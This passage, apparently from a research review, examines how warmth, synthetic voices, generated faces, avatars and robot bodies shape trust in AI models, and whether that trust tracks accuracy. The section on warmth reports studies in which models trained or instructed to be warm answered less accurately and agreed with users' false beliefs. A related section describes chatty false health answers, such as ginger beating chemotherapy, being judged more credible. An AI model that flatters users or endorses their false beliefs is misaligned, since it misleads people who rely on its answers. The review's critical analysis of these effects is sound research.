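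The correlations do not show this, because people's impressions depended on much more than the design. The eight combinations of cues explained only 1.6% of the variation in perceived human likeness. Most of the rest came from differences between people who had seen the same design. Some people give high ratings to everything, which produces a correlation between any two ratings. Trust could also be the cause, if people who already trust an adviser come to see it as more of a person. Random assignment avoids these problems because it spreads generous raters and trusting people roughly evenly across the designs.

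However, Reani and colleagues' experiment does not rule out a small effect on trust. If the whole correlation between perceived human likeness and affective trust were causal, each extra point of perceived human likeness would add about 0.41 points of trust. The most humanlike design raised perceived human likeness by 0.57 points compared with the most machinelike one, so it would have raised trust by about 0.24 points. With only about 157 people per design, the experiment could easily have missed an effect that small.

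A recent experiment has a similar limitation. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. They divided trust into beliefs about the assistant's ability, its integrity (being honest and principled) and its benevolence (having the user's interests in mind). Among people who found the assistant equally intelligent, those who saw it as more of a person also thought it more benevolent, but not significantly more able or principled.

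This suggests that a humanlike cue might persuade users that an assistant is on their side without making it seem any better at its job. But everyone saw an assistant with the same humanlike features, so the experiment cannot show that adding them would make an assistant seem more benevolent. The trust game gives some reason to doubt that it would, because sending points in that game depends on expecting goodwill from the chatbot, and humanlike cues made no difference there.

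Mao and colleagues' experiment shows how far a correlation can overstate an effect. They varied whether people saw the assistant perform one function or three. Seeing three functions made it seem more versatile, and people who found it more versatile also found it more intelligent. If that link were entirely causal, seeing three functions instead of one should have raised perceived intelligence by about 0.23 on the study's standardized scale. The actual effect was 0.13, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

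Comparing people's trust before and after they use a chatbot is no more reliable. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people adjusted eight aspects of a chatbot's personality with sliders and reported greater trust afterwards. But everyone had the sliders, so trust may have risen just because people had spent time with a capable chatbot.

### Warmth and competence

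*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that tone can affect trust. The researchers instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 model to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of two traits at a time. The traits were warmth and competence for 58 people, and cognitive empathy (working out what the user feels) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling) for another 57. Each person tried all nine combinations of levels for their two traits. The table shows how much ratings on a seven-point scale rose between the minimal and maximal levels.

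| Trait | Perceived human likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| Competence | No significant effect | 2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | No significant effect |

Warmth increased trust, but competence increased it almost four times as much without making the chatbot seem significantly more human. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human but did not significantly increase trust.

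Nearly all of warmth's effect on trust (0.54 of the 0.60 points) came from the increase from minimal to medium warmth. People may have been penalizing a cold chatbot more than rewarding a warm one, in which case making an already friendly assistant friendlier would increase trust little. Kadambi's participants tried nine versions in a row, which makes the differences between them obvious, whereas Schimmelpfennig's participants met only one. That may be why Kadambi and colleagues found an effect on trust and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did not.

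### When warmth changes the answers

Making a chatbot warmer can also make its answers worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to sound warmer and then checked their answers. The models were GPT-4o and four with publicly available weights, ranging from small to large.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite each of the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, and told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained the five models on the rewritten replies. They tested accuracy with questions that had clear answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

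The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, a relative increase of about 60%. The researchers also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

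| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Ibrahim and colleagues' summary gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst-affected models and messages. The averages in the table better reflect the typical effect. The warm models were also about 40% more likely than the originals to agree with a user's false belief, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

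Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. This suggests that the warm models had not simply lost knowledge. They seem to have become less willing to give unwelcome answers, but that does not fully explain their extra errors on plain questions, in which the user stated no belief.

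One possible reason is that language models learn from human writing, in which people often soften or avoid the truth to be kind. Another is that people who rate a model's answers during training may prefer a friendly answer to a correct one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest both explanations but tested neither.

Instructing a model to be warm can also cause the problem. When the researchers did this with three models, the effects were smaller and less consistent than with training, but one model's accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when users stated a false belief. In their trust experiments, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues and Kadambi and colleagues also used instructions to make their chatbots warmer, and some of Kadambi's participants asked about biology and American history. The warmer chatbots may have given different answers as well as friendlier ones, so the change in trust may not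 be due to tone alone.

The size of the effect in current assistants is uncertain. All five models date from 2024, and large developers use more elaborate training, which might preserve accuracy. Messages that combine sadness with a factual question may also be rare. But companies that build companion apps may train their models on more intimate conversations than the study used. The problem has already occurred in a widely used product. OpenAI reversed a change to GPT-4o's personality over concerns that it had become more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, but have not shown that this works.

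Their experiment had no users, so it does not show whether people would believe the wrong answers. Kadambi's results suggest that people would trust a warm model less if they noticed its mistakes, since competence mattered far more to them than warmth. But people often ask a chatbot questions they cannot answer themselves, and they have little reason to check a reply that confirms a false belief they already hold.

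## Humanlike voices

When an assistant speaks a reply instead of displaying it as text, the listener also hears pitch, pace and tone, which give continuous hints about the speaker's age, sex, mood and confidence. The same sentence can sound sure or unsure, a difference that a writer has to put into words. Live speech systems such as ChatGPT's voice mode can also time their replies, laugh, and stop talking when the user interrupts.

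Hearing someone can make them seem to have more of a mind. *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) cites experiments in which people rated a person as more thoughtful and rational after hearing a recorded interview than after reading its transcript. If the same is true of machines, users may trust a talking assistant more than a text-only one. But a voice that sounds slightly wrong might repel people, as some androids do.

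### Eerie voices

Most earlier studies of voices on their own found no uncanny valley. The more human a voice sounded, the more people liked it. In *Deviation from typical organic voices best explains a vocal uncanny valley*, Diel and Lewis (2024) suspected that these studies had left out the kinds of voices that would fall into an uncanny valley.

Diel and Lewis had 50 psychology students rate voice clips, each about five seconds long, for eeriness, strangeness and human likeness. Some clips were of ordinary speakers, and others were synthetic, ranging from the bleeps of the film robot R2-D2 to commercial text-to-speech voices. The rest were ordinary voices severely distorted with software, and people with conditions that damage the voice, such as vocal fold paralysis.

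Diel and Lewis found no uncanny valley when they included only the ordinary and synthetic voices. When they added the distorted and damaged voices, a curve with two dips fitted the ratings better than a straight line.

This valley is rather different from Mori's. He was writing about machines that come close to passing for human, but the eeriest voices here came from real people who were ill or whose voices had been electronically distorted. The synthetic voices that came close to human speech were not especially eerie, and students rated one of IBM's about as humanlike as an ordinary speaker. Diel and Lewis conclude that modern synthetic voices escape the valley, but the support for this is a little thin. With only ordinary and synthetic voices included, neither a straight line nor a curve fitted significantly, and they judged from the plotted curve that eeriness did not rise anywhere along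 the scale.

Students found the damaged voices eerier than ordinary or synthetic voices but no harder to classify as human or not, which again counts against categorization conflict as the cause of eeriness. Distortion made human voices eerier by 3.43 standard deviations and cats' meows by 2.16, which fits the idea that people are more sensitive to flaws in things they know well. However, the difference could also arise because distortion can make speech hard to understand, whereas meows contain no words.

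In a second experiment, 35 students found distorted voices eerier than synthetic ones but credited both with about as much of a mind, so mind perception does not explain the difference in eeriness.

Short clips of neutral sentences cannot show how a voice comes across in conversation. Diel and Lewis suggest that an otherwise good synthetic voice might still be eerie if it sounded cheerful about something sad, a perceptual mismatch between tone and words.

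### Clones that pass for people

A voice clone is a synthetic copy of a particular person's voice. For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned the voices of 40 people with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs, using about four minutes of recordings of each person. They also used the company's software to create 40 generic voices that were not copies of anyone. In each of three experiments, 50 British listeners judged whether each voice was a real human or AI. The table shows how often they answered "human".

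| Voices in the experiment | Real people | Clones | Generic AI voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people and generic AI voices | 81% | | 41% |
| Real people and clones | 62% | 58% | |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Listeners could usually tell generic voices from real ones, but they could barely tell clones from real people. In the experiment with only clones and real people, *d′* was 0.10, where zero means listeners cannot tell the two apart.

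The recordings of real people were the same in every experiment, yet listeners judged 81% of them to be human in one and only 62% in another. Lavan and colleagues think convincing clones made listeners doubt their own judgment. The researchers also removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have made the real people sound less natural.

Some studies have found that AI-generated faces look more real than photographs of people, but Lavan and colleagues found no such effect for voices overall. By contrast, *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors in the acceptance and evaluation of AI-generated mindfulness exercises* reports that people judged unlabelled AI voices to be human more often than they did real human voices. Mindfulness exercises suit a calm, even delivery, which may have made the AI voices more convincing.

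Lavan and colleagues also asked listeners to rate how trustworthy the voices sounded, from 0 to 100. In the experiment with generic AI voices, those voices averaged 57.9 and real people 53.8. In the experiment with clones, the clones averaged 58.9 and real people 57.1, but that difference was not significant. An AI voice can therefore sound more trustworthy than a real person's even though listeners find it less human.

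These ratings do not show how much people would trust an AI assistant with such a voice. Listeners gave them before learning that any of the voices were artificial, so they probably thought they were rating people. The voices were also reading sentences about rainbows, so listeners did not have to rely on anything they heard.

AI voices have no general advantage over human ones. In *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, listeners who knew the speaker found a clone less trustworthy than a recording, or about as trustworthy, while listeners who didn't tended to prefer the clone. According to the Max Planck Society's *How attractive do AI voices sound?* (2025), people often mistake synthetic voices for human ones but generally find them less attractive.

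### A car called Iris

Waytz, Heafner and Epley tested whether a voice makes people trust a machine they know is a machine. They put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, while others had a car that could control its own steering and speed. A third group had the same self-driving car, but with a name (Iris), a gender (female) and a recorded human voice.

After a first drive of about six minutes, participants rated how much they trusted the car. On the second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit their car, in a crash the researchers had made practically unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault. The researchers measured the change in each person's heart rate, and 42 students rated from videos how startled each person looked. Waytz and colleagues treated staying calm as a behavioural sign of trust.

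People with Iris stayed calmer than people with the plain self-driving car, by 0.68 standard deviations. Their trust ratings were also higher, but not significantly (*p* = 0.14). They blamed the car and its makers less for the crash, by 0.44 standard deviations. The car's abilities were the same in both groups, so better driving cannot explain the differences.

It is less clear that the voice explains these results. Iris also had a name and a sex, and the experiment cannot separate their effects from those of the voice. In the plain car, an experimenter followed a script to explain the car's features and describe what was about to happen. The experiment therefore compared a recorded voice that seemed to belong to the car with a live person giving much the same information.

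Calmness is also a doubtful measure of trust. People with the plain self-driving car said they trusted it much more than drivers of the ordinary car trusted theirs (by 0.98 standard deviations), but they were no calmer in the crash. If calmness reflected trust, they should have been calmer. Even if Iris made people calmer, the experiment does not show that they would have let it drive in a situation it could not handle.

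### The same answers, read and heard

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, came closer to isolating the voice. They had 2,165 American adults ask what looked like a language model 20 set questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. Half the participants read the prewritten answers, and the other half read them while a synthetic female voice spoke them. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

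The voice made the system seem more human, though by less than one point on a 25-point scale, or roughly 0.17 standard deviations. People who heard it also rated the answers as more accurate, even though everyone got the same answers. This is the clearest sign so far that a humanlike cue can make people more confident in what an assistant tells them without making the assistant any better.

The voice had much less effect on the other measures. It did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the system overall, or whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere. It also had no effect on ratings of risk, but people were rating how risky it would be if the system were wrong, so someone who completely trusted an answer about a drug could still rate the risk as high.

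The word "I" had little effect. It did not make the system seem more human, though people rated answers about medication as more accurate with "I" and answers about careers as less accurate. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" suggested expertise about medication but personal opinion about careers. The study tested two cues across five subjects, so some differences like these could also be due to chance.

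Even the main result may have a cause other than the humanlike voice. People in the voice group got every answer both in writing and aloud, so they may have paid more attention to it or found it easier to follow. Either could make an answer more convincing. A third group that read the answers with the key words highlighted, or heard them in a flat robotic voice, would have helped to rule this out. With about 43,000 accuracy ratings, even a very small difference could also be statistically significant.

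Some of the same researchers later used the same design to compare 1,530 American adults from four generations, Generation Z to baby boomers (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*). Speech again raised anthropomorphism and perceived accuracy, and a summary from Google Research describes the increase as consistent across the generations. Using "I" again had no general effect. The two papers are so similar that they may share participants, so the second may not be an independent replication.

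Neither paper tests what happens when the system has a track record. Cohn and colleagues cite an investment experiment by Torre and others in which people put more money into a system with a standard southern English accent than into ones with accents from cities such as Liverpool and Birmingham, but only when the system paid good returns. This suggests that an appealing voice may not do much to make people trust a system that gives them bad results, at least when they can see those results.

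### Four weeks of talking to ChatGPT

People who use a voice assistant every day might come to trust or depend on it in ways that a single session would not reveal. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. The researchers also varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT.

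Both voices came from ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, with different instructions. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, prints them in full. The engaging voice was instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", express feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions. The neutral voice was instructed to be formal and efficient, and to keep the same tone whatever the user felt. These instructions would change the words as well as the delivery, so any difference in the voices' effects would not have come from sound alone.

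Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Neither the type of voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of them. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported some differences between voice and text, so accounts based on it may give a different impression.

The trial had roughly 330 people in each of the text and voice groups, enough for a simple comparison to reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. A large average effect over four weeks is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a small one, or a large one among a few vulnerable users. Trust was also not among its four main outcomes, and someone can believe everything an assistant tells them without becoming lonely or dependent on it.

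Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to do worse, whichever version they had. But the researchers assigned the voice and not the amount of use, so it is uncertain whether heavier use led to the worse outcomes. Heavy use might make people lonelier, or lonely people might turn to the chatbot more.

If an engaging voice keeps people talking for longer, comparing only people who spent the same amount of time would remove that part of its effect. It could also introduce a bias, because someone who talks for an hour a day to a formal, distant voice may differ in many ways from someone who talks for an hour to an engaging one. To separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the amount of use, researchers would have to assign both at random.

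### Whether speech earns more trust than text

Speech probably makes people rate an answer as more accurate than the same answer in text alone. The evidence for this is moderate at best, because it comes from one experimental design, with set questions and a single synthetic voice. Evidence that speech makes people trust an assistant more in general is weak. Overall ratings of trustworthiness did not change in the 2024 experiment, and the voice was not the only thing that could have reassured the calmer passengers in the driving simulator. None of these studies measured how often people acted on wrong answers, so they cannot show whether speech leads to worse decisions.

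Cohn and colleagues nevertheless recommend that developers use a voice only when a model is likely to be right, or make the voice sound uncertain when the model may be wrong. A hesitant tone would help users calibrate their trust if it reliably accompanied the answers most likely to be wrong. Users get no such warning from a voice that sounds equally confident about everything.

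## Faces, avatars and robot bodies

Mori's advice to stop well short of full human likeness is out of date for still pictures, because image generators now produce faces that many people take for photographs of real people. Talking avatars and physical robots are harder to make lifelike, since they also have to move convincingly.

### Pictures that pass for photographs

Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, matched 400 photographs of real people with 400 faces generated by StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains one neural network to generate pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. When 315 people each sorted 128 of the faces into real and synthetic, they were right 48.2% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Another 219 people first learned about common flaws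 in generated pictures and got feedback on their answers, but were still right only 59% of the time.

Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers* quotes the claim in the researchers' paper that image generators "have passed through the uncanny valley". These experiments did not measure eeriness, but looking artificial can hardly make a face eerie if viewers cannot tell it from a photograph. An artificial figure therefore seems able to reach Mori's second peak, at least in a still picture.

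In *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), Miller, Steward and colleagues split Nightingale and Farid's data by race and found that people had judged White AI faces to be human more often than White human faces. They called this effect hyperrealism and did not find it for faces of other races. They then showed the White faces to 124 White Americans and found the same effect. Their explanation for the difference between races is that about 69% of the faces used to train StyleGAN2 were White, so the software learned to make White faces best. People who mistook more of the AI faces for humans were also more confident in their answers about those faces.

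Both studies used a generator that is now several years old, and results with newer generators conflict. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used ChatGPT to create a fictional counterpart for each of 96 real photographs. The 110 participants were right only 43% of the time, because they took most of the fakes for real. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) used faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, and its 172 participants were right 65% of the time.

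| Faces | Generator | Generated faces judged real | Real faces judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid, White | StyleGAN2 | 70% | 52% |
| Nightingale and Farid, other | StyleGAN2 | 51% | 51% |
| Miller and colleagues, White | StyleGAN2 | 66% | 51% |
| Kramer and colleagues, mixed | ChatGPT | about 72% | 58% |
| Ivory and colleagues, mixed | Adobe Firefly | 43% | 74% |

(The ChatGPT row gives plain averages, to match the other rows. Kramer's statistical model puts the figures at 80% and 62%. Ivory's paper reports shares of all trials, which are half as large as the percentages here.)

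Hyperrealism is probably no longer confined to White faces. Only a quarter of the faces in Kramer's study were White, yet people called 72% of the fakes real. If every White fake had fooled everyone, and people had judged the other fakes just as they judged real photographs, the figure would have been about 69%.

The generators may not be the only reason for the gap between the last two rows. Ivory's participants saw labelled examples first and practised with feedback, whereas Kramer's got no training. Kramer's team also adjusted the colour, contrast and blur of the generated pictures to match the photographs, which could have hidden a useful clue. In Ivory's study, people who reported paying more attention to skin smoothness were more accurate.

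Even in 2026, some generated faces easily pass as real, while others often don't. They probably pass more often outside an experiment, because nobody has warned the viewer that half the faces are fake.

### Why generated faces look trustworthy

In a third experiment by Nightingale and Farid, 223 people rated how trustworthy the faces looked on a scale from 1 to 7. Synthetic faces averaged 4.82 and real ones 4.48. The difference is small but surprising, because the researchers had hoped that synthetic faces might look less trustworthy, which would help people spot them.

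Looking trustworthy does not seem to depend on looking real, so it is unlikely that the synthetic faces benefited from passing as real. A later study by Alexis McGuire and colleagues, *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, compared real faces, GAN faces and faces from Adobe Firefly. Their average trust ratings were 4.03, 4.36 and 4.70, according to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*. The Firefly faces were rated the most trustworthy even though they looked less real than the GAN faces.

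Smiling does not explain the ratings in the 2022 study either, since more of the real faces were smiling (65.5%, compared with 58.8% of the synthetic ones). Nightingale and Farid suggested that the synthetic faces were rated more trustworthy because they looked more average. Image generators tend to produce typical faces, and people tend to trust typical faces more.

Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, tested this on the 1,200 faces from McGuire's study. They located 478 points on each face and measured how far these were from the average real face of the same sex and race. Generated faces were more average than real ones, but more average faces were no more likely to be judged real. The link with trust varied across 24 groups of faces, divided by source, sex and race. More average faces were trusted more in ten groups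 and less in one, and the other 13 showed no significant relationship.

Their figures suggest that averageness would add roughly 0.1 points to trust in generated faces, while the actual gaps between generated and real faces were 0.33 points for GAN faces and 0.67 for Firefly faces. The estimate is based on two findings across the 24 groups: a face one standard deviation more average scored about 0.17 points higher for trust, and generated faces were about half a standard deviation more average than real ones. Averageness also cannot explain why people trusted Firefly faces more than GAN faces, because the two were about equally average.

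The measure covers only the shape of a face, so skin and lighting could explain some of what it leaves unexplained. Adobe trained Firefly on stock photographs and openly licensed pictures, and stock photographs tend to show pleasant-looking people in good light. The real faces came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where the quality varies. If skin and lighting do matter, the finding is partly about flattering pictures and would also apply to good portraits of real people.

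Whatever the cause, users can't learn anything about an assistant from the rating, because a developer chooses the assistant's face separately from the model that writes its answers. The same face could be used for a system that is right 95% of the time or 50% of the time. Yet people form an impression of a face within about a tenth of a second, before they have any evidence of how its owner behaves. A developer could also generate hundreds of faces, have people rate them and use the highest-rated one, which would probably gain more trust than the average differences above suggest.

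It is less certain that such a face makes people trust an *assistant*. The participants rated strangers' faces and had no advice to follow. In Reani and colleagues' experiment, giving a financial chatbot a photo of a man did not significantly raise trust. A first impression may matter most when people know nothing else, as with a stranger's social media profile, and may fade once the assistant starts answering questions.

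### Faces that move and talk

Talking avatars give viewers more chances to notice that something is wrong. In early 2024, researchers in Germany tested experimentally whether a less realistic presenter would therefore be better for science videos. They expected viewers to trust cartoon presenters more, partly because people are used to friendly cartoon characters.

In one study, 491 viewers each watched one of four one-minute videos made with the AI video generator HeyGen. The presenter was a man or a woman, in either a realistic or a cartoon-like style, and gave the same talk about gene therapy for colour blindness in all four. The researchers did not tell viewers beforehand that the presenter was artificial. After watching, viewers rated the presenter's expertise, integrity and benevolence.

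Contrary to the researchers' expectations, viewers rated the realistic presenters higher on all three qualities. The differences were small, with realism explaining about 1% of the variation in ratings of expertise, 3% for integrity and 4% for benevolence. Every video used the same script, so the extra trust came from the presentation. That counts as a distortion by the first of the two tests, though trusting the talk did no harm because it was based on real research.

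The finding for expertise is the least certain. The cartoon man got the highest rating of the four presenters (3.91 out of 5) and the cartoon woman the lowest (3.44), so one unconvincing cartoon may account for much of the difference. The researchers could not rule this out because they used only one video of each kind. The results for integrity and benevolence did not depend significantly on the presenter's sex. About a fifth of the viewers are missing from each of these analyses, apparently because many answered "don't know" when asked to judge an avatar's character.

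Viewers rated the realistic presenters in the experiment only 2.90 out of 5 for realism, compared with 2.07 for the cartoons. The researchers acknowledge that their avatars may not have been realistic enough to seem uncanny, so the experiment does not show that talking avatars now avoid the uncanny valley.

In *A multidimensional measurement of photorealistic avatar quality of experience*, Cutler, Naderi and colleagues (2024) had people rate clips of real video and of video-call avatars ranging from cartoons to near-perfect copies of a person. Liking rose in a straight line with realism, and they found no uncanny valley. People also found less realistic avatars creepier and less trustworthy than real video.

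However, for all but the least realistic avatars, eight of the ten qualities people rated were strongly correlated. Viewers may have been rating their general impression of each clip rather than eight separate qualities, in which case the trust ratings add little to the realism ratings. An avatar in a video call also represents a real colleague, so trusting it means trusting that person, not a machine.

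In an experiment by Canales and others, cited by Cutler and colleagues, an avatar played a doctor. The avatar's style made no significant difference to trust, although people preferred a doctor halfway between realistic and caricature. Cutler and colleagues attribute this result to the realistic doctors not being very realistic. The software used to make them scored only 2.3 out of 5 for realism in Cutler's own tests. This explanation is plausible, but the realistic presenters in the German experiment scored only slightly higher, on a different scale, and viewers did trust them more.

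Cutler and colleagues also cite work by Frampton-Clerk and others in which avatars could unsettle people when their lips moved in time with the speech but the rest of the face stayed still. This fits the perceptual mismatch account, since the lifelike mouth clashes with the still face. The best avatars may now avoid this problem. *Real or Rendered*, a short 2026 paper, reports that even people familiar with AI mistook some AI-generated avatars for real people.

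### Robot bodies

There is much more research on robots, because engineers have been giving them heads, arms and faces for decades. In *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction*, Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) pooled 78 studies with about 6,000 participants and found that humanlike design had a medium-sized positive effect overall. But most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot, where a positive effect mainly means that people saw it more favourably.

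Humanlike design did not improve task performance, make people feel safer around a robot or increase their empathy for it. Its benefits were consistent for social robots but not in other fields. That makes sense, because a social robot's job includes getting on well with people, while a friendly face does not help an industrial robot with tasks like lifting.

A body can therefore improve people's opinion of a machine without improving what they achieve with it. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) describes an experiment by Kulms and Kopp with a similar result for advice. The experiment compared advisers that people perceived as a computer, a virtual character or a human. People said they trusted the more humanlike advisers more, but this did not affect how much they relied on the advice, which depended mainly on how good it was.

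This comparison of assistants with and without a humanlike form is the most useful one here because it measured both what people said and what they did. If it holds generally, a face or a body inflates trust ratings more than it distorts decisions. But people can respond to the quality of advice only if they can judge it, and a patient asking about a rare disease usually cannot. An earlier review that Alipour and colleagues cite is more worrying, because it pointed to several studies in which attractive, humanlike agents gained more trust regardless of their expertise or reliability.

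In an experiment by Salem and others, people found a humanoid robot more likeable and more humanlike when it gestured as it spoke, even if the gestures only partly matched its words. According to the mismatch account, those gestures should have caused some unease. Perhaps people are less likely to notice a mismatched gesture than a badly made eye, or expect less precision from something that is obviously a robot.

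### Whether eeriness protects users

A strange-looking assistant might make people wary enough not to trust it too much. Some researchers have suggested that the uncanny valley works as a safeguard, because discomfort prompts people to examine what a machine tells them.

Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of eeriness and trust. Many reported that an uncanny appearance lowered trust, while others found no effect. Several studies failed to make anyone uneasy, so they could not show how unease affects trust. Most of the 53 used still pictures or imaginary scenarios and asked people how much they trusted the agent. In the investment game with robot faces, where participants had a bonus at stake, the dip in trust was small.

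Lower trust also does not always improve judgment, because a user who trusts the AI less may reject good advice as well as bad. Suppose the imaginary user who follows 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice sees an eerie avatar that lowers both rates by 10 points. If the AI is right 80 times out of 100, the user's correct decisions fall from 70 to 64, but if it is right only 40 times, they rise from 70 to 72.

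Eeriness would be a real safeguard only if it increased people's rejection of wrong advice more than their rejection of right advice. That could happen if discomfort made them check answers more carefully. None of the studies here tested this by giving people right and wrong advice from both an eerie assistant and an otherwise identical one that was not eerie. The realistic presenters in the German experiment did not make viewers more sceptical, but they were probably not eerie enough to test the idea.

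Eeriness is also an unreliable safeguard because it comes from flaws in the picture or the movement, such as skin that looks wrong or a face that stays still while the mouth talks. A company can fix these flaws without making the answers any more accurate. A scammer has good reason to choose a face that puts people at ease, and the ratings of Firefly faces suggest that it does not have to look completely real.

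## Following advice that is wrong

People can trust a friendly assistant more without making worse decisions, so a direct test of judgment needs an assistant that gives wrong answers. *Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026) describes such a test. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one of a set of sample questions and got a false answer in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. People found the false answers more credible in the highly conversational style.

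*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes one false answer in which the assistant claimed that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People who got such claims in a chatty style rated them as more credible than people who got them in a plainer style. Both groups may still have had doubts, so the result doesn't mean that most people believed the claims.

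Since every answer was false, the experiment also cannot show whether the chatty style affected people's ability to tell true answers from false ones. The style might have made true answers more credible by the same amount. Participants rated credibility but did not have to choose a treatment.

Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to the unflattering version of the machine heuristic, which they say includes the belief that machines cannot detect emotions. The chatty style seems to have kept this belief from coming to mind. If that is right, the extra credibility was a distortion, because an assistant's ability to detect emotions has no bearing on whether ginger cures cancer. But the explanation is less certain than the effect. In an earlier conference abstract about the same 477 people, Liao and Sundar credited social presence, the sense of being in someone's company. Both could play a part.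 The researchers randomly assigned the style, but not people's beliefs about machines or their sense of company, so the evidence for either explanation is partly correlational.

### Who clicks to check

Liao and Sundar also tested whether checking tools could counteract the effect. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second group could not go on until they clicked a button that checked the answer, a third could choose whether to click it, and a fourth had no tool. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, so the icon alone was not enough.

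When clicking was optional, nearly half of the participants clicked. Because they chose to, they may already have differed from those who didn't. Someone who already found the ginger claim absurd might click to confirm their doubt and then give the claim the same low rating they would have given anyway.

To avoid this problem, researchers can compare everyone who had the optional button, including those who didn't click it, with everyone who had no button. Suppose that half of people click and that checking lowers the credibility rating they give by one point. The group's average then falls by half a point. If the people who click were simply more sceptical to begin with, they will still give lower ratings than the people who don't, but the group's average will not fall. The comparison is simpler for the required button, because everyone in that group had to click.

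There is good evidence that some people check a chatbot's answers more than others do. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to record which pages 199 people opened while they answered six factual questions with a chatbot's help. Of these, 82 used ordinary websites to check on all six questions, and 63 on none. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked it, so checking seems to be mostly a habit they already had.

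People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check other sources. Yazan and colleagues describe this as an effect of prior trust, but they asked about trust after the task, so some people may have lost trust because they checked and found mistakes.

Checking did not always help, either. People who opened a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, and the choice of questions helps explain why. Yazan and colleagues had deliberately chosen wrong answers that were common in search results, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm the chatbot's mistake. For example, one question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but many websites name Asian elephants. The result is a reason for caution when searching for answers to questions like these, but it does not show that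 web searches are useless in general.

### Warmth with right and wrong answers

Yazan and colleagues mainly studied whether access to web search reduces reliance on chatbots, but they also tested warmth. Their test is especially useful because the chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Half the participants used a neutral chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The others used a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The researchers made the warm answers by rewriting the neutral ones, so the first reply contained the same facts in both versions.

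Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with the chatbot. For someone with an even chance of agreeing with the neutral version, the estimates work out as follows:

| The chatbot's answer | Chance of agreeing with the warm version | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 66% | 49% to 79% |
| Wrong | 67% | 52% to 80% |

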